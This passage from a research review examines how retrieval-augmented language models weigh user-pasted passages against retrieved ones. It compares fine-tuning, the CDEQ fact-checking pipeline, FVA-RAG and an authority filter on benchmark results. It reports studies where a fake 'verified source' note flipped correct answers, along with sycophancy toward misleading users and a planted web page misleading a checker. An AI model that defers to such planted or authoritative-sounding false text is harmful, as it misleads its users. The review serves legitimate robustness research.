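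| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 73.8 | 35.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama, training from debates | 91.9 | 44.9 | 92.6 |

Accuracy rose with both true and false passages, so the models hadn't just learned to distrust retrieved text. With false passages, they did only slightly better than with no passage. That is about as much as one could expect, since a model that rejects the passage can rely only on its own knowledge.

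Part of the gain came from training models to finish their answers, not from how they chose a source. Some fine-tuned models stopped too early and wrote "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", which counted as wrong. In the tests on Qwen, leaving out the part of the training that discouraged this lowered scores by 4.1 points on average, while leaving out the debates lowered them by 2.8.

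The contradictory passages are the closest match to ABDD. Qwen could answer only 29.7% of these questions unaided but reached 90.6% after training, so it must have used some cue in the passages to choose between them. The cue could be a real mark of unreliability. It could also be something like position, because Huang and colleagues kept the passages in the benchmark's order. Shuffling the passages would test this. All of the passages were retrieved, so the experiment could not measure a preference for user-supplied text.

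Research on sycophancy has the opposite limitation, since it trains models to resist users but usually without a retrieved passage. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) improved resistance to misleading users on science questions and left accuracy about the same. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested four open models with two kinds of follow-up message, one that merely insisted the first answer was wrong and one that gave evidence for the right answer. It argues that training should make models yield less to insistence without making them less responsive to evidence. Instructions against sycophancy must also do both. A pasted paragraph resembles the message that gives evidence, even when the paragraph is false.

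As of October 2026, Li and colleagues' trial appears to be the only published test of whether a training method changes how models weigh user passages against retrieved ones. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a design that would suit further tests. Researchers would pair the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update or insufficient evidence, and count justified and unjustified changes of answer separately. To measure authority bias, they would also have to present each update once as the user's text and once as the database's. People should write the false passages, so that a machine-written style doesn't reveal which ones are false.

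## Whether outside fact-checking reduces the bias

A web search could supply the outside evidence that prompts and fine-tuning lack. Li and colleagues used one in their own method, Conflict Detection Enhanced Query (CDEQ). It finds the sentences on which two passages disagree, checks them online, and identifies for the answering model which passage did better in that check. In Llama 3 8B, CDEQ reduced the bias gap by two thirds or more, but its effect on accuracy is less clear.

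### The steps of CDEQ

Li and colleagues' example about the CEO of OpenAI is short enough to illustrate the steps of CDEQ, although they didn't run CDEQ on it. In the user's sentence, Jobs became CEO, while in the retrieved sentence, Altman has been CEO since 2019.

1. CDEQ splits both passages into sentences. Here there is one on each side, but two passages of five sentences would make 25 possible pairs.
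2. ChatGPT looks for pairs that concern the same matter and contradict each other.
3. CDEQ breaks those sentences into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, such as "Jobs became CEO of OpenAI" and "Altman has been CEO of OpenAI since 2019".
4. A fact-checking program called FacTool searches the web for each fact through Serper, a service that supplies Google results.
5. CDEQ scores each sentence according to the source of the evidence and how well it matches.
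6. It combines the sentence scores into one score per passage.
7. It writes both scores into the final prompt, with a statement that one provider is more reliable than the other. The two passages and the question follow, and the model answers.

If everything works, the prompt might include a score of 0.9 for the database and 0.1 for the user, and the model should answer "Altman". These scores are invented, because the paper doesn't give the scale or the formulas for steps 5 and 6.

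The second step could go wrong here because the two sentences don't strictly contradict each other, since Jobs could have been CEO before 2019. A strict reader would find no conflict and let the false claim through to the answering model. The pairs in ABDD should be easier because the two passages usually give different answers in otherwise identical sentences.

Combining the scores can also favour a passage that gets the relevant fact wrong. Suppose the user's passage named the wrong CEO but gave Altman's correct date of birth, while the database had only the date wrong. Each would be right about one disputed fact, and the total might favour the user's passage even though the question was about the CEO. Li and colleagues expect altered passages to contain a lot of false information, but in ABDD normally only the answer is false. Judging each disputed fact separately would be safer.

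### Results and cost

Li and colleagues tested CDEQ on the same samples of 1,000 pairs that they had used to measure the bias of Llama 3 8B.

| Replacement | Bias gap before | Bias gap with CDEQ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 8.6 points | 2.8 points | 67% |
| Corpus | 15.4 points | 5.3 points | 66% |
| Typeswap | 4.4 points | 1.1 points | 75% |

The corpus result matters most because LoRA fine-tuning had done worst on that set with Llama 2 7B. A ten-point fall is also far too large to be due to chance with samples of this size.

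CDEQ took 4.29 seconds per question, compared with 0.41 for step-by-step prompting. Finding the conflict took 1.48 seconds, searching 1.28, judging the evidence 1.16 and answering 0.37. Li and colleagues couldn't measure ChatGPT's working time, so they assumed it matched the 0.37 seconds of the answering step. Their estimate seems to allow for only one ChatGPT call per stage, and passages with several conflicts could take much longer.

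A system could save time by searching only when it finds a conflict. On these figures, a question without a conflict would take about 1.85 seconds. If one question in ten involved a conflict, the average would be about 2.1 seconds. But every question would still pass through ChatGPT, and the searches would send parts of the user's text to another company. Some users couldn't share a contract or a medical record that way.

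### What the smaller gap leaves open

The Llama 3 results include only the size of the gap after CDEQ, without its sign or the two error rates behind it.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing error rates matter. Suppose Llama 3 follows the verdict in a share f of conflicts and answers as it did before in the rest. Suppose also that the verdict is wrong with probability w, whichever source supplied the false passage. For the corpus set,

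Error with a false user passage = f × w + (1 − f) × 21.5%

Error with a false retrieved passage = f × w + (1 − f) × 6.1%

Subtracting the second line from the first removes f × w and leaves a gap of (1 − f) × 15.4 points. A gap of 5.3 points would mean that the model followed the verdict in about 66% of conflicts. The gap does not measure how often the verdict was right.

| Share of correct verdicts | Errors with a false user passage | Errors with a false retrieved passage | Bias gap | Average error |
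|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 5.3 points | 8.0% |
| 86.2% | 16.4% | 11.1% | 5.3 points | 13.8% |
| 75% | 23.8% | 18.5% | 5.3 points | 21.1% |
| 50% | 40.2% | 34.9% | 5.3 points | 37.5% |

On these assumptions, deciding the verdicts by coin toss would reduce the gap as much as using a good fact-checker, but it would also nearly triple the average error, which was 13.8% without CDEQ. Verdicts improve the answers only if they are right in more than 86.2% of conflicts, because Llama 3's answers already matched the true passage that often without them.

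The alias results suggest that this concern is more than theoretical. Since an alias isn't false, a perfect fact-checker should find both passages equally accurate. Yet CDEQ reduced the alias gap by 67%, almost exactly as much as it reduced the corpus gap. Two possible explanations don't require the checker to have found an error. It may have rated the original wording higher because it matched the web page more closely, or it may have issued largely arbitrary verdicts that the model then followed.

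Li and colleagues write that CDEQ made correct answers more likely in Llama 3, but they give no figures. They also present charts for Llama 2 7B covering false user passages and false retrieved passages, and describe CDEQ as the most effective of the three remedies. CDEQ therefore probably improved accuracy, but it is unclear by how much.

The printed CDEQ prompt also leaves out the rule that the answer must be a single entity. Without it, a model could give a longer reply that mentions both answers, so the effect on the error rates would depend on how the researchers scored such replies.

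### How reliable the fact-checker is

The quality of the verdicts depends heavily on FacTool (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023). For ordinary factual text, FacTool uses a language model to extract claims of at most 15 words and write two search queries for each. It then collects the short extracts from Google's results page, and the model uses them to label the claim true or false.

Chern and colleagues compared outside fact-checking with models that checked claims from memory, using 233 claims from ChatGPT's answers to real questions. Of these, 177 were true and 56 false. The rates for false claims below follow from the study's published precision and recall.

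| Checker | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT from memory | 90.4% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
| ChatGPT with FacTool | 73.4% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 from memory | 84.7% | 53.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 with FacTool | 85.3% | 80.4% | 84.1% |

ChatGPT rejected only 16 of the 56 false claims from memory, but 43 when it searched for evidence with FacTool. It also began to reject many true claims, so its overall accuracy didn't improve. A checker that called every claim true would have scored 76%. Chern and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to faulty reasoning. In one case, ChatGPT concluded that the modern fortune cookie was not invented in the United States, then cited evidence that a man in San Francisco had invented it.

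CDEQ used ChatGPT-3.5 for this work. If the model judged the true and false claims in each pair separately, at the rates above, it would label both correctly 56% of the time, label both wrongly 6% of the time, and give both the same label in the remaining 37%. Breaking those ties at random would produce the right verdict in about 75% of conflicts, below the 86.2% that Llama 3 needed. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 83%.

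The real figure for ABDD is probably higher. A page that confirms one answer often refutes the other, so the two judgements aren't independent, and graded scores would leave fewer ties. The passages also come from Wikipedia, and a search can often find the article from which the true passage was taken, which makes this an unusually easy test for a web-based checker.

Newer models would make fewer of the reasoning errors, since both versions of FacTool used models from 2023. But better reasoning won't always settle a conflict between search results. Chern and colleagues mention the claim that Jupiter has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre. Some pages gave 1.326, which rounds to 1.33, yet GPT-4 misjudged the claim. Numbers were also the type of answer on which Li and colleagues found strong authority bias.

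### Following the verdict

The answering model in CDEQ only has to do what the prompt suggests, not get better at judging passages, and models readily follow statements about reliability. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) use "authority bias" to mean deference to sources that a prompt describes as verified, which is almost the opposite of how Li and colleagues use the term. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was a wrong answer.

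This note changed between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted it. In the five open models, the note was more effective when it sounded more authoritative. In most of the eight models, it also had more influence than a user who claimed to be a domain expert.

CDEQ in effect counters the model's deference to the user by getting it to defer to a checker. This should work well when the checker is right, but the experiment suggests that a wrong verdict could override a correct answer just as easily. The experiment is an imperfect comparison, because its note named an answer, while CDEQ tells the model which passage is more reliable and shows it both.

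A reliable check seems to help a newer model. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, had Claude Opus 5 look up invented colour codes for invented items and allowed it to abstain. In one run, the model could call a separate tool that always returned the correct code. It called the tool in all 144 conversations and gave the right answer every time, including in the 96 conversations that contained a false code.

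In a later run without that tool and with somewhat different prompts, the model accepted a false code from a stored record in 14 of 24 trials. Marking a record as unchecked seems to be a poor substitute for checking it. With the marking, the model accepted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, and when the record was correct, it gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. The marked record also differed in other ways, so the marking may not have caused that drop.

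Two further conditions would show what CDEQ's checking contributes. In the first, the model would receive random verdicts in the same wording. If the gap shrank as much as it did with real verdicts, the presence of a reliability statement would explain the reduction in bias. Only a comparison of error rates could then show whether the search helps. In the second, the model would receive the search results without a verdict. If it did as well as it does with one, the scoring steps would be unnecessary.

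### Facts that a search can't settle

CDEQ adds a third source, the web, and uses it to judge the other two. This works for encyclopaedic questions but is much less suitable for other material that people paste into a prompt.

Private facts are the clearest problem for outside fact-checking. *CAAFC* (2026) examined 245 claims that three language models had all misjudged. For 63 of them, most or all of the models rated the evidence supplied with the claim above the results of a Google search. These 63 claims each concerned a particular person or company, and no public source could confirm or refute them.

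Fact-checking can easily mark down a true statement because the search finds no page about it. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that a model judging claims without an explicit rule confuses evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence that refutes it. The researchers therefore added a third verdict, "insufficient", and gave the model three worked examples. FacTool has no such verdict, only "true" and "false". If a manager pastes in an amendment signed this morning, the search will find nothing, and CDEQ might score the amendment as less factual than an old contract whose terms appear on a website. The final prompt also has no wording for a tie, so it would always describe one side as more reliable.

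Checking recent facts does require a search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) used facts that had changed after mid-February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna could answer only 24 of 103 open questions about them from memory. But old pages stay online after a fact has changed, and FacTool reads only short extracts, which may not include a date. If the user gives the new value and the database has the old one, several outdated pages could give the database the better score. The same could happen with the ABDD questions, since some details in the original Wikipedia paragraphs have probably changed.

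Web pages also aren't always independent of the passage being checked. If the user copied a false paragraph from a popular page, the checker may find that page and treat it as confirmation. An attacker who planted the page would then have misled both the user and the checker. CDEQ takes the source of the evidence into account, which should help, but it would also have to detect copies of the same text on different sites.

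### Searching for evidence against a draft

A search for a false claim often finds pages that repeat it. Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, gives the example of a question about the health benefits of eating glass, for which a retriever may return satire and debunked myths because they share its words. His method therefore searches for evidence that the system's own answer is wrong.

The system first retrieves passages and writes a draft answer in the usual way. A language model then writes queries that would reveal a mistake in the draft, and the retriever runs them. Finally, a small classifier estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. The contradiction score is the highest of these probabilities:

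s = max P(contradiction between the draft and passage j)

If s is at least 0.5, the system discards the draft and writes a new answer from both sets of passages. For example, if the draft named Jobs and three new passages had probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, s would be 0.9 and the system would write a new answer.

Ravishankara tested this with GPT-4o on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which are about common misconceptions. For comparison, he prompted GPT-4o to imitate two older methods that check whether the retrieved passages are adequate. All methods searched stored collections of web extracts, and one collection contained additional counter-evidence.

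| Method | Standard collection | Collection with more counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| CRAG | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| FVA-RAG | 79.8% | 80.1% |

The new method has a substantial advantage of six to nine points, but it also got some questions wrong that Self-RAG got right. With the collection that had more counter-evidence, there were 60 such questions, compared with 124 that the new method got right and Self-RAG got wrong. The new method overturned 239 drafts with this collection and 200 with the standard one, but got only two more answers right overall.

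Using the highest probability makes false alarms more likely as the number of passages grows. If each passage had a 10% chance of being misclassified as a contradiction, three independent passages would overturn a correct draft 27% of the time. The paper gives no accuracy for the drafts before revision, so the number of correct drafts that the system made incorrect is unknown.

TruthfulQA also suits the method, because common myths usually have pages that debunk them. On a question about last year's enrolment at a small school, a search for a refutation would often find nothing, and the draft would stay unchanged whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers, and the test included no user passages.

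### Filtering passages by their source

In *AuthorityBench*, a model scores the web address of each retrieved document from 0 to 9, and the authority filter keeps only the highest-scoring documents. The model doesn't read the documents, so the filter doesn't check their claims. The researchers tested it on 120 yes-or-no questions about topics such as medicine and current affairs, with ten Bing results for each question. They compared it with filters based on the documents' relevance to the question and their usefulness for answering it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each filter kept one document.

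| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

The authority filter worked best for all five models. Filtering by relevance made four of them worse, which is a concern because ordinary retrievers rank passages mainly by relevance. With ten unfiltered documents, the models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

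However, the questions favoured the authority filter, because the researchers chose subjects on which obscure sites often spread misinformation and deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sources. With 120 questions, chance could also shift any one score by about eight points. The gains would probably be smaller in a company database, where all the documents may come from the same publisher.

Scores based on addresses have predictable errors too. Without the text of the pages, Qwen3 14B rated social media sites an average of 2.4 points higher than PageRank did, apparently because their brands are well known. It also rated the official sites of local authorities and schools far above their PageRank, probably correctly, since PageRank depends on links and few other sites link to them. A familiar address is therefore some evidence of reliability, but it can't show whether a particular social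 media post is true.

### When the user's passage has no publisher

One AuthorityBench question is whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic's website says it doesn't, but several lifestyle blogs claim it does. Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph from one of those blogs without its URL. None of the three designs has been tested on such a case, but their steps suggest what would happen.

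| Design | The pasted blog paragraph | A private fact that the user has right |
|---|---|---|
| CDEQ | Checks its claims online, where it could find the Mayo Clinic page | May score it as false because no page confirms it |
| FVA-RAG | Looks for a refutation only if the draft repeats the claim | Leaves it in place if the draft adopted it and nothing public contradicts it |
| Authority filter | Has no address to score | Has no address to score |

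CDEQ suits authority bias best when the facts are public. It checks the user's passage and the retrieved one in the same way, using evidence from other pages, so it doesn't matter if a passage has no publisher. FVA-RAG doesn't need to know the user's source either, but it checks only the answer the model has already chosen. If nothing online contradicts that answer, any bias in the first choice remains.

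The designer of an authority filter would have to decide how to handle the user's paragraph, which has no address. Giving it a score of zero would remove it, even if it were accurate. Exempting it could make the bias worse, because it would always stay in the prompt while the filter removed most of the passages that might contradict it.

A combined design could avoid some of these problems. It would check disputed public claims as CDEQ does, look for evidence on both sides, and weigh that evidence by the authority of the pages it came from. If it found no relevant page, it would report that it couldn't check the claim and leave both scores out of the prompt. The model could then tell the user that the two passages disagree, or ask which document is current.
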